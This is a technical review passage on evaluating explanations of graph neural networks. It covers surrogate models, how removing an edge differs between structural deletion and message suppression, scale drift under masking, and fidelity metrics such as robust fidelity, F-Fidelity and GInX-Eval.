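A weakness of the comparison on BA-Shapes is that Wang and colleagues had to convert gradients into scores between 0 and 1, and the ROC-AUC of a saliency map could range from 0.5 to 1 depending on the settings. They averaged over many settings to reduce the problem. On Cora, which has no known answer, they measured how few edges received high scores. PGExplainer was more sensitive to the model's accuracy than any other method by that measure, but the measure does not show whether the high-scoring edges are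 the right ones.

### Changes that the experiments did not cover

All these scores come from GCNs with two or three layers that classify nodes rather than whole molecules. The methods could rank differently in deeper models, where the products have more factors, and in GATs, where removing an edge changes the weights of the remaining messages. Wang and colleagues report averages without their spread, and because the measure squares each gap, a few nodes with large errors could dominate an average over 60 or 200 nodes.

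The perturbations also cover a narrow range of changes. They alter each edge independently and never add one. A chemist who replaces a chemical group changes several bonds at once and leaves the others alone. In a graph with 50 edges, independent deletion with probability 0.5 produces any particular combination about once in $10^{15}$ draws. A surrogate could therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the change that matters to the user. Edge noise has a different problem. A citation in Cora or Citeseer is either present or absent, so the model's training data contained no partial edges.

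### A linear network trained to imitate the model

Most later work on surrogates has tried to match something other than local changes. *Distill n' Explain* (DnX) trains a simple graph convolution, which is linear in the node features, to imitate the original GNN's output probabilities for every node. It then searches for the nodes that matter most to this linear model. DnX needs only the original model's outputs, not its gradients or internal vectors.

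Across eight datasets, the imitation matched the original GCN's labels for between 86.6 and 99.9 per cent of nodes. It was trained on the GCN's outputs for all of these nodes, so these figures are little evidence of how well it would match the GCN on new inputs.

*Distill n' Explain* proves a bound for an explanation $E_u$ under the measure of Agarwal and colleagues:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|+1}\sum_{G'} \bigl\lVert \Phi(G') - \Phi(t(G',E_u)) \bigr\rVert_2 \;\le\; \gamma\,\bigl\lVert \Delta \tilde{A}^L_u \bigr\rVert_2 + 2\alpha.$$

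The sum runs over the original graph and its $|\mathcal{K}|$ perturbed copies. The first term on the right reflects how much the mask changes the linear network's message weights, and $\alpha$ is the largest allowed gap between the original model and its imitation. $\alpha$ appears twice because the proof goes from the original model to the imitation on the full graph, applies the mask to the imitation, and then returns to the original model.

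The proof therefore requires the imitation to be accurate on perturbed and masked graphs, but DnX trains it on neither. An imitation that is nearly perfect on the original graph may still have a large $\alpha$ on those graphs. The bound also covers only noise in the features. If $\alpha$ were small throughout a neighbourhood, the imitation would match local changes as well as outputs, because if two functions differ by at most 0.01 everywhere, their changes between any two inputs differ by at most 0.02. No experiment in the paper measures this.

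The linear network did not have to imitate the full model closely for DnX to find the planted answers. The lowest agreement between the two, 86.6 per cent, was on a dataset where DnX still found 94.6 per cent of the correct nodes. The linear network confused many of the classes within the planted patterns, but it distinguished pattern nodes from the rest well enough for DnX to find them.

The node weights in DnX's own masks rank the nodes, but they do not define a subgraph that fully reproduces the output either. In DnX's main version, the weights must add up to 1. If two nodes contribute 3 and 1 to a single logit of 4, the closest possible masked output is therefore 3, with all the weight on the first node.

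### A second classifier trained on weighted graphs

In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues propose a surrogate for a different purpose, which is to handle the fractional edge weights that soft masks create and ordinary training graphs lack. Their method, STORE, first explains the original GNN. It then gives edges inside the explanation higher random weights than those outside, and trains a new GNN on both the weighted and original graphs. It explains the new GNN and repeats the process up to three times.

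They call the new GNN a surrogate but train it to predict the dataset's labels, not the original model's outputs. Where the original model makes a mistake, training pushes the surrogate towards the correct label. Chen and colleagues checked how often the two models still agree on ordinary test graphs. In the table, the chance level is the agreement expected between two models with these accuracies and independent errors. The last row gives the share of top-ranked edges that the two models' explanations have in common.

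| | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Chance level | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Shared explanation edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The agreement is about halfway between chance and full agreement. On MUTAG, the surrogate and the original model disagree on one molecule in five, and for those molecules an explanation of the surrogate explains a prediction that the original model did not make. The overlap between explanations has no chance level to compare it with, and it would be high for any two explanations that each keep most of the graph.

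Chen and colleagues also prove that the two models share an explanation if both are close to the lowest possible error rate and the task has only one valid explanation. The second assumption excludes molecules in which either of two groups would be a valid explanation on its own. They define this assumption only for explanations of the task, but their proof also applies it to explanations of the classifiers. STORE matches labels moderately well. Chen and colleagues do not report the gap between probabilities or how the two models respond to the same perturbation.

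### A polynomial model in place of the original

Changing the model can also avoid the mismatch between model and surrogate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* introduces PolyGIN, a version of GIN that replaces each ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, with a trained $\theta$ for each component, and normalises by multiplying each component by another trained number. Each layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ layers a logit is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$ in the node features.

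Integrated gradients can be computed exactly when the model is a polynomial of known degree, because Gauss–Legendre quadrature gives the exact average gradient using only a few points on the path. Other models need an approximation from many points. With four layers, the gradient has a degree of at most 15, so eight points are enough. The attributions then add up to the difference between the logits at the input and at the baseline, apart from rounding.

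PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN's on all five datasets, and slightly higher on one. But the guarantee does not apply to an existing GNN with ReLUs, so a user has to train and deploy the polynomial model instead. The guarantee also covers only node features, although the same counting works for edges. A four-layer PolyGIN has degree at most 30 in its edge weights, so 15 points would be enough for a path along which only those weights change.

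Exact attributions match the difference in output between the baseline and the input, but they need not match small changes near the input. For the score $x^2$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0, the exact attribution is 1. If this is read as a rate of change, lowering $x$ by 0.1 should lower the score by 0.1, but the score falls by 0.19. This error comes from averaging the gradient over the whole path, so more accurate integration cannot remove it.

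## What it means to remove an edge

For many GNNs, there are at least two ways to run the model on a subgraph, and they can give different outputs. Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the graph unchanged and sets the edge's message to zero.

In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni illustrate the difference between structural deletion and message suppression with a node that averages messages from three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. If an explanation removes two of the edges, structural deletion leaves the node with one neighbour, whose message has a weight of 1. With message suppression, the node still divides by three, so the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3.

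Whether the surviving edge reproduces the original output depends on what the other two neighbours were sending:

| Messages from the three neighbours | Full graph | Third edge only, structural deletion | Third edge only, message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When all three neighbours send a 3, keeping only the third edge reproduces the full model's output exactly under structural deletion but gives only a third of it under message suppression. When only the third neighbour sends anything, keeping only its edge reproduces the output exactly under message suppression but triples it under structural deletion.

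The correct method depends on the question. A chemist would need structural deletion to learn what the model would predict for a molecule without a certain bond, but message suppression to learn how much one message contributes to the existing prediction.

### What standard software does

PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, offers both without drawing attention to the difference. In its source code for message passing, the edge mask multiplies each message after the layer has computed it. A GCN layer typically computes its degree coefficients before message passing starts, according to the library's *create_gnn.rst*, so the mask leaves them unchanged. The library's source code for the fidelity metric computes Fid+ and Fid- by running the model with these masks, so the scores measure the effect of suppressing messages.

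The same library can also extract an explanation as a separate graph, using a function in PyTorch Geometric's *explanation.py*. The function drops the unselected edges from the edge list, so running the model on the result is structural deletion. A user could get a perfect Fid- from the library, run the model on the extracted subgraph as a check, and get a different label without having made a mistake. The function keeps every edge with a mask value above zero, so an unthresholded soft mask may yield the whole graph.

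### When the two methods agree

Di Mauro and colleagues write a message-passing layer as

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \phi\Bigl(h_v,\ \mathfrak{A}_{(u,v)\in E}\bigl[c_{uv}(E,H)\,\psi(h_u,h_v)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\psi$ computes the message from *u* to *v*, and $c_{uv}$ is a coefficient that may depend on the set of edges $E$ and on the matrix $H$ of all node vectors. The aggregator $\mathfrak{A}$ combines the messages, for instance by adding them, and $\phi$ updates the node. They prove that structural deletion and message suppression give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

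- **The aggregator absorbs zero:** adding messages of zero never changes its result.
- **The coefficients are edge-set free:** removing some edges never changes the coefficients of the others.

The last step, which turns node vectors into a prediction, must also depend only on those vectors. The result then holds for any graph, any trained weights and any set of removed edges.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Both methods start from the same node features. Suppose they have the same node vectors before some layer. Every surviving edge then carries the same message with the same coefficient in both, because the coefficients are edge-set free. The methods differ only in that structural deletion leaves out the removed messages, while message suppression includes them as zeros, which do not change the aggregator's result. The node vectors after the layer are therefore the same too, and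 by induction so is the final output.

GIN meets both conditions because it adds up its messages with coefficients of 1. A layer that takes a mean does not, because a message set to zero still counts in the denominator. GCN and attention layers add up their messages, but their coefficients depend on the edges. In the GCN example at the start, a neighbour with no other edges had a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \times 2} \approx 0.35$ at a node with three neighbours. Deleting the node's other two edges raises this weight to $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.50$. It also lowers the degrees of the two neighbours that lost an edge, so the messages they send elsewhere get larger. In an attention layer, the weights at a node add up to 1. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first edge raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4, whereas suppressing its message leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2.

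For layers that add up their messages, there is an exact formula for the gap at the first layer. If $U$ is the set of removed edges, the sums that node *v* receives under the two methods differ by

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\bigl[c_{uv}(E\setminus U, X) - c_{uv}(E, X)\bigr]\,\psi(x_u,x_v).$$

The sum covers only the edges that the explanation keeps, because removed edges contribute nothing under either method. The gap therefore comes entirely from the change in the kept edges' weights. Averaging three messages gives each a weight of 1/3, so for a kept message of 3 the formula gives $(1 - 1/3) \times 3 = 2$, which is the difference between the two outputs in the table. In later layers, the messages also differ.

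A bigger change in the coefficients does not always produce a bigger gap. If two coefficients each rise by 2 and their messages are 1 and −1, the changes cancel and the gap is 0. If one coefficient rises by 1 and its message is 1, the gap is 1.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer could multiply each of *n* messages by *n* and then take their mean. This breaks both conditions, but the result equals a plain sum.

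Di Mauro and colleagues checked the theory on untrained models by removing every possible set of edges from a small graph. The largest difference in the logit between the two methods was zero for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a revised version of GAT. For GraphSAGE, which can use either a sum or a mean, it was zero with the sum and 0.410 with the mean. Because the models had random weights, these results show that gaps can occur but are weak evidence of their size after training.

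### Crossing the explainer with the test

The choice between deletion and suppression arises both in building an explanation and in testing it. Di Mauro and colleagues varied the choice at both stages. They ranked edges with integrated gradients, using a variable for each edge that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The structural ranking applies this variable before the layer computes its degrees or attention weights, while the message ranking uses it to scale the finished message.

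They then tested each ranking under both methods of removal. They removed the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of edges, recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell, and took the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the top-ranked edges matter more to the output. Like Fid+, this area measures necessity rather than sufficiency.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets and used GIN, GCN and GATv2 models with two to five layers, although GATv2 was used on only four of the datasets. Each combination of dataset and architecture had ten models at each depth, trained with different random seeds, and up to 50 test graphs were explained per model. The main analysis excluded the models for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, because they were little better than guessing. This left eight datasets for GCN and three for GATv2.

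The GIN models served as a control, since the theory predicts no difference for them. The largest gap in their logits was about 0.00001, which is rounding error.

In 10 of the 11 other combinations, which ranking did better depended on how the test removed edges. In nine of those, each ranking had the larger area when the test used the same removal method as the explainer. The table shows five of the 11 combinations; a negative number means the other ranking did better.

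| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

The areas cover removal of up to half the edges, so dividing an area by 0.5 gives the average lead in logits. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, the larger MUTAG collection, the average lead under structural deletion is about 1.8, which is large for a two-class model.

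Synth-Dist, a synthetic task about the distance between two planted houses, is the case where the test mattered but the same ranking won both times. The exception is BA-2Motifs, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero overall, but positive with two layers and negative with three, four and five.

A benchmark that compares two explainers under a single removal method may therefore favor the explainer that uses that method. The result also depends on whether the output is measured as logits or probabilities. With probabilities, the counts are again 10 and nine, but BA-2Motifs now shows the effect and SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, does not.

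Another choice is what counts as one edge. GNNs treat an undirected edge as two arrows, one in each direction, and Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed the arrows separately in their main analysis. In a molecule, removing one arrow cuts a bond in only one direction, which has no chemical meaning. When they grouped each pair of arrows into one edge, each ranking did best under its own method in all 11 combinations.

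### Weaker results for GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer involves the same choice, because its soft mask can be applied before or after the layer computes its coefficients. Di Mauro and colleagues tested both versions. Each version did best under its own method of removal in only four of the 11 combinations. On BA-MultiShapes, a synthetic dataset with several planted shapes, each version did worse under its own method.

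They also took the rankings from the PyTorch Geometric version and tested each one under both methods. The logit areas differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, and message suppression gave the larger area in five of those seven. For BA-2Motifs, message suppression gave the larger area in logits but the smaller one in probabilities.

Noise in the explainer may be part of the reason. Different random starts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and in a separate experiment the rankings showed no sign of having settled after as many as 1,600 rounds of training. The test also measures necessity, which GNNExplainer does not optimise for, so there is less reason to expect a match than with integrated gradients.

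SubgraphX beat GNNExplainer by a wide margin in the earlier test, which zeroed node features. In a smaller comparison, Di Mauro and colleagues instead deleted the same number of edges for each explainer, and deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted label more often in seven of nine combinations. The two tests also used different models and datasets, so the method of removal may not fully explain the difference in results.

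Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that a larger area means a better explanation. Structural deletion can produce impossible molecules, and message suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training. All three GATv2 combinations used molecular datasets. The authors chose the logit as the main measure only after discarding an earlier run.

The larger limitation for using a subgraph as a surrogate is that the experiment measured only necessity. The theory also covers sufficiency, because it holds for any set of removed edges. But keeping only a small explanation may remove 90 per cent of the edges, and the experiment stopped at 50. The coefficients on the remaining edges can change much more when so many edges are removed, and these results don't show how far the two versions of the surrogate would differ.

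### Removing nodes and features

Deleting edges leaves the nodes at their ends in the graph. If a molecule has 20 atoms and the explanation contains five, the other 15 remain as isolated nodes, and their features still enter the pooled vector that represents the molecule. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) reports high accuracy on graphs with no edges left, due to the remaining node features, and recommends deleting isolated nodes as well. With mean pooling, however, deleting nodes raises the weight of every remaining node, just as deleting edges raises the weight of every remaining message at a node that averages its messages.

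Explainers differ in how they remove a node. SubgraphX keeps the node's edges and sets its features to zero, which is also the default ("zero_filling") in DIG, a library that implements the method. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) also keeps the graph but replaces the features with their mean. *GraphSVX* (2021) disconnects the node from the graph. A distant node, such as one three steps from the target, cannot affect the target once the nodes in between are disconnected, so it would appear irrelevant when tested alone. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path to the target and gives the nodes along it average features.

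A dropped message also needs a replacement value. Zero is one option, but it reduces the total signal in the network. GraphMask, an explainer included in PyTorch Geometric, instead fills in a replacement vector for each message it drops.

### Scale drift

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call this shrinkage "scale drift". They ran GNNs with masks built from the known correct explanation, to rule out a poor choice of edges as the cause. The vector representing the whole graph still moved away from its original position.

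They define the message scale $S$ of a layer as the mean squared length of its messages. Let $\rho_e$ be the mask value of edge $e$, and let $\eta_e$ be that edge's share of the layer's total squared length. Their Theorem 1 states that masking reduces the scale to

$$\frac{S_{\text{masked}}}{S} \le 1 - \sum_{e}(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e,$$

and the proof in fact gives equality. Suppose that a layer has ten equally long messages and the mask keeps three at full weight and seven at half weight. The ratio is then $1 - 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.475$, so the mask removes more than half of the scale.

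For a hard mask, this result is less informative than it looks. If the mask keeps three of the ten messages, the ratio is 0.3 because the seven dropped messages count as zeros in the average, even though the three kept messages are unchanged. Any harm comes in the next layer, because nodes that received less usually send less.

The theorem does not cover that next step, because its proof holds the inputs of each layer at their original values, as if the mask applied to that layer alone. In practice, an explainer such as GNNExplainer masks every layer at once, so the second layer receives vectors already altered by masking in the first. Luo, Yin and colleagues add up the logarithms of the separate ratios and conclude that drift grows at least linearly with depth. But each ratio describes a different hypothetical run, so the sum of their logarithms does not describe the scale in any actual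 run.

In an actual run, the drift can be worse than this sum suggests, or it can reverse. In a network that only adds up messages, with no self-connections or constant terms, a mask value of 0.5 on every edge makes messages half as long in the first layer, a quarter as long in the second and an eighth as long in the third. In the theorem, messages in every layer are half their original length. The drift reverses when masking makes messages longer. If a node receives messages of 5 and −4, it passes on their sum, 1. Masking the −4 makes it pass on 5, so the next message is five times as long. An explanation that drops the evidence against a class could have this effect.

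In the measurements, masking usually shrank the messages. When the mask was the correct explanation, the message scale in both GCN and GIN models was below the original at the first layer, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers.

Deleting edges can cause scale drift, just as masking them can. In a GIN, structural deletion gives the same output as message suppression, so it shrinks the signal just as much. The two methods differ in a layer that averages its messages, because structural deletion raises the weights of the remaining messages.

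### Noise in place of zeros

Luo, Yin and colleagues propose to replace an unwanted message with noise of the same length. For a message $m$, they draw a vector $\epsilon$ that has the length of $m$ but points in a random direction, and send

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon.$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the original message, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. Its squared length is $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2$ plus a cross term that averages to zero, so the average squared length is $\lVert m\rVert^2$ for every $\rho$.

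This guarantee applies to single messages, but a node's update uses their sum. Four identical messages of length 1 add up to a vector of length 4, while four random vectors of length 1 typically add up to a length of about 2 because they partly cancel. Replacing messages with noise therefore still shrinks the sum when the original messages are similar, though less than replacing them with zeros does, and it enlarges the sum when the original messages cancel.

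With noise, the removed edges still send messages, and the length of each message still reflects the original. The surrogate's output also varies from run to run, so there is no single output to compare with the full model's.

The explainer built on this idea, NICE, trains a small network to choose a value of $\rho$ for each edge, much as PGExplainer does for its masks. The loss penalises any fall in the log-probability of the predicted class, averaged over 16 draws of noise. It also penalises variation between draws and large values of $\rho$. NICE then computes edge scores by integrating gradients from pure noise up to the chosen values. The loss does not penalise a rise in the probability, so NICE, like GNNExplainer, is not trained to reproduce the model's output.

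Luo, Yin and colleagues compared noise with masking by applying both to the same edges. They did this for the correct explanation and, separately, for random edge sets of the same size. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the predicted class; a smaller fall is better.

| Dataset | Correct edges, masking | Correct edges, noise | Random edges, masking | Random edges, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
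| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Luo, Yin and colleagues report in the main text that noise reduces the fall by 78.8 per cent, but this is the average for the correct edges on Rings-Count and Rings-Max alone. On the other four datasets, noise made little difference with the correct edges, and with random edges it did worse than masking. They acknowledge that noise benefits predictions less consistently than internal vectors. A small change in an internal vector can also accompany a large change in the prediction. On Benzene, masking with the correct edges moved the vector for the whole graph by only 3 per cent of its length, but the log-probability fell by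 0.77, which means the probability fell by about half.

Even the large gains on the ring datasets are hard to attribute to the explanation, because with noise on Rings-Count, random edges preserved the prediction almost as well as the correct ones. In that case, an output close to the original is not evidence that the selected edges produced it.

The test closest to sufficiency keeps the top-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of edges and measures how well the model's prediction is preserved. NICE's lead over other explainers narrowed as the subgraphs grew. On Fluoride-Carbonyl it was well ahead with 10 and 30 per cent of the edges, while on Alkane-Carbonyl it was first at 10 per cent and among the best at larger sizes. Luo, Yin and colleagues present these results as curves without a table of values. All the models explained were GINs, so the results do not depend on the choice between structural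 deletion and message suppression. They do not show how NICE would rank on a GCN or an attention network, where that choice matters.

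## Subgraphs unlike anything the model was trained on

The nitro group (NO₂), one of the known answers in MUTAG, has two bonds, while a connected molecule of 25 atoms has at least 24. Testing whether the nitro group is sufficient requires running the model on a graph of three atoms, although it was trained on whole molecules. This input is out of distribution (unlike the training graphs), so the model's output on it may mean little. If the probability falls, the cause may be missing evidence or the unfamiliar input, and Fid- cannot distinguish the two.

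Zheng and colleagues explain that a classifier's low error rate places no limit on how wrong its output on an explanation can be. An accurate classifier's outputs must be close to the true class probabilities only on graphs that are likely to occur, and an explanation may never occur by itself.

### How a correct subgraph fails and a wrong one passes

Consider two made-up models. Let $n$ be the number of atoms in a molecule, and let $N$ be 1 if it contains a nitro group and 0 if not. The models compute the logits

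$$z_A = 4N - 2 + 0.2(n-25), \qquad z_B = 4N - 2 - 0.2(n-25),$$

and the sigmoid function turns each into a probability of being mutagenic. If every training molecule has 25 atoms, the last term is always zero in training, so the training data cannot favour one model over the other. They differ only on molecules of other sizes.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 atoms, with a nitro group | 0.88 | 0.88 |
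| 25 atoms, without one | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nitro group alone | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Three carbon atoms alone | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Both models use the nitro group to classify the training molecules. In model A, the nitro group still fails the sufficiency test, with a Fid- of 0.80. In model B, three carbon atoms pass the test with a Fid- of −0.04 and reproduce the original output more closely than the nitro group does.

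Trained models show signs of the same problem. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a GIN trained on MUTAG classified valid toxic fragments as non-toxic. The vectors it computed for these fragments also lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules in a two-dimensional projection, though such projections can distort distances.

They then scored explanations by 1 minus the average absolute change in probability, so a perfect score is 1. The known answers scored only about 0.5 on every dataset that had them except Benzene, a set of molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring. On BA-2Motifs, random edge weights scored highest. On MNISTbin, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the known answer scored highest with its weights inverted, which keeps exactly the wrong edges.

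Size may explain part of that last result. The known answer covers 23.5 per cent of the edges in MNISTbin, so its inverse keeps about three quarters of the edges, which gives it an advantage in any test of sufficiency.

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much explanation subgraphs differ in structure from the original graphs. It compares their node degrees, clustering and spectra using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. On MUTAG, the three distances added up to 1.03 for the known correct explanations and 0.81 for PGExplainer's explanations. The subgraphs look different from the molecules in MUTAG, but these distances don't measure how much the difference affects the model's output.

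### Robust fidelity: removing only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues' solution is to keep the model and make the test inputs less unusual. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random operation that keeps each edge with probability $\alpha$. For a graph $G$ with explanation $S$ and label $y$, their robust scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))_y\bigr],$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G)_y - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))_y\bigr].$$

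They set $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and average over 50 samples. The necessity score therefore removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges, while the sufficiency score keeps the whole explanation and removes about a tenth of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph unchanged, so every explanation scores zero.

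To justify the small changes, Zheng and colleagues assume that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^\delta$, where $d$ is the number of edges separating the input from the nearest typical graph. With $\delta = 0.1$, the two agree 90 per cent of the time after two edges are removed, but only 71 per cent of the time after 28 are removed.

To get a reference ranking, they removed up to 90 per cent of the correct edges from the known answers, added up to 90 per cent of the other edges, and counted how many edges differed between each result and the known answer. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and this distance. The correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. As explanations get worse, Fid+ should fall and Fid- should rise.

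| Dataset and model | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG, GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles, GCN | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid, GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are synthetic node-classification tasks with rings or grids attached to a tree. On MUTAG, the ordinary scores were nearly useless for the GCN but worked well for the GIN, so their reliability depends on the model as well as the explanation's size.

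On Tree-Grid with a GIN, all the scores ranked the explanations in the opposite order to the reference ranking. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the model may not rely on the planted grid, and a score that disagrees with the reference ranking might accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

The near-perfect correlations are also easier to achieve than they look. Each one ranks only six levels of missing edges, with the proportion of added edges held fixed. The experiment therefore tests whether a score responds to missing edges, but not whether it penalises irrelevant ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole graph gets the best value on their scores, as it does on the ordinary ones.

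Robust fidelity does not measure whether the subgraph alone reproduces the model's output. Suppose a model gives a molecule a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 if either nitro bond is missing, and no other bond matters. An empty explanation has an ordinary Fid- of 0.60, but its robust Fid- is only 0.11 because both nitro bonds remain in 81 per cent of the samples. A reader used to the ordinary scale could therefore mistake the empty explanation for a respectable one.

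Published scores can therefore be close together. On MUTAG, Chen and colleagues found robust Fid- values between 0.145 and 0.162 for six explainers. These scores measure how the original model's output changes when the input graph loses a few edges outside the explanation. They can rank explanations, but they are weak evidence of whether any of the subgraphs could replace the full input.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on inputs with gaps

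Robust fidelity still relies on the original model staying accurate when small parts of its input are missing, which it may not do. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that masking 10 per cent of the pixels at random cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 73 to 42 per cent. They also point out that removing a fixed fraction of a large explanation can still remove a large part of the input.

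F-Fidelity addresses both problems:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their elements masked at random, using the true labels.
2. Remove random elements from the explanation, or from everything outside it, and never remove more than a fraction $\beta$ of the whole input.
3. Average the change in the copy's accuracy over 50 random removals.

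By default $\beta$ is 0.1, and the fraction to remove is 0.5 unless this exceeds the limit. If an explanation covers 10 of 100 elements, the necessity score removes five of them. The sufficiency score would remove 45 of the other 90, but the limit reduces this to 10.

F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model without using any explanation. ROAR, an earlier method for images, removes the pixels an explainer selects and then retrains the model, so the shape of the gaps can reveal the class even when the missing pixels contain no information about it. F-Fidelity also needs only one fine-tuned model for all explainers. Comparing two explainers took 4,026 seconds, against 7,378 for ROAR.

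The experiments covered images, sensor readings and text, but no graphs. To create a reference ranking, Zheng and colleagues replaced increasing amounts of an established explainer's output with noise, in six steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations with that ranking. The ideal correlation is −1 for "removing", which refers to necessity, and 1 for "keeping", which refers to sufficiency.

| Data, explainer and test | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
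|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-squared, removing | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM, removing | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Boiler faults, integrated gradients, keeping | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

For GradCAM, a gradient method for images, the ordinary necessity score ranked explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order, and even F-Fidelity recovered that order only partly. In the sufficiency tests, which kept the important pixels, all four evaluation methods ranked the explanations perfectly on both image datasets, so the unfamiliar inputs damaged only the necessity ranking. On text, ordinary fidelity did about as well as F-Fidelity, and the F-Fidelity paper recommends the simpler score for models that tolerate missing inputs.

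One objection is that the fine-tuned copy is no longer the model being explained. Zheng and colleagues reply that fine-tuning barely changes accuracy on complete inputs, that the two models mostly agree on those inputs, and that GradCAM highlights similar regions for both. They also report that a larger $\beta$ lowers the agreement, and present $\beta = 0.1$ as a compromise.

This reply is only partly convincing. For one network on the Boiler data, fine-tuning raised accuracy on complete inputs from 82.2 to 86.4 per cent, so at least 4 per cent of its predictions must have changed. More importantly, Zheng and colleagues say the fine-tuning is meant to smooth the decision boundaries around each input, so it alters the model's local behaviour, which is what general unfaithfulness measures.

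The theory behind F-Fidelity also concerns labels more than the original model. By its definition, an explanation is good if the selected part of the input preserves the distribution of the true label. The main theorem shows how to recover the right size for an explanation, assuming that the fine-tuned copy gives the correct probabilities for masked inputs. A good F-Fidelity score therefore shows that the explanation matters to the fine-tuned copy, which has been trained to handle masked inputs. Neither score involves running any model on a small explanation alone.

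### GInX-Eval: fine-tuning after the explanation is gone

Amara and colleagues bring the ROAR approach to graphs. For each explainer, they remove the top-ranked 10 per cent of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tune the GNN on what remains, and measure its test accuracy. They repeat this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. If $t$ is the fraction removed, the two scores are

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t),$$

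$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8} (1-t)\bigl[\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\bigr].$$

A high GInX score means that the model cannot make up for the missing edges even after more training. EdgeRank gives more weight to accuracy lost when the earliest edges are removed. A fall in accuracy of 0.30 adds 0.30 to the EdgeRank score if it comes from removing the first tenth of the edges, but only 0.06 if it comes from removing the ninth tenth.

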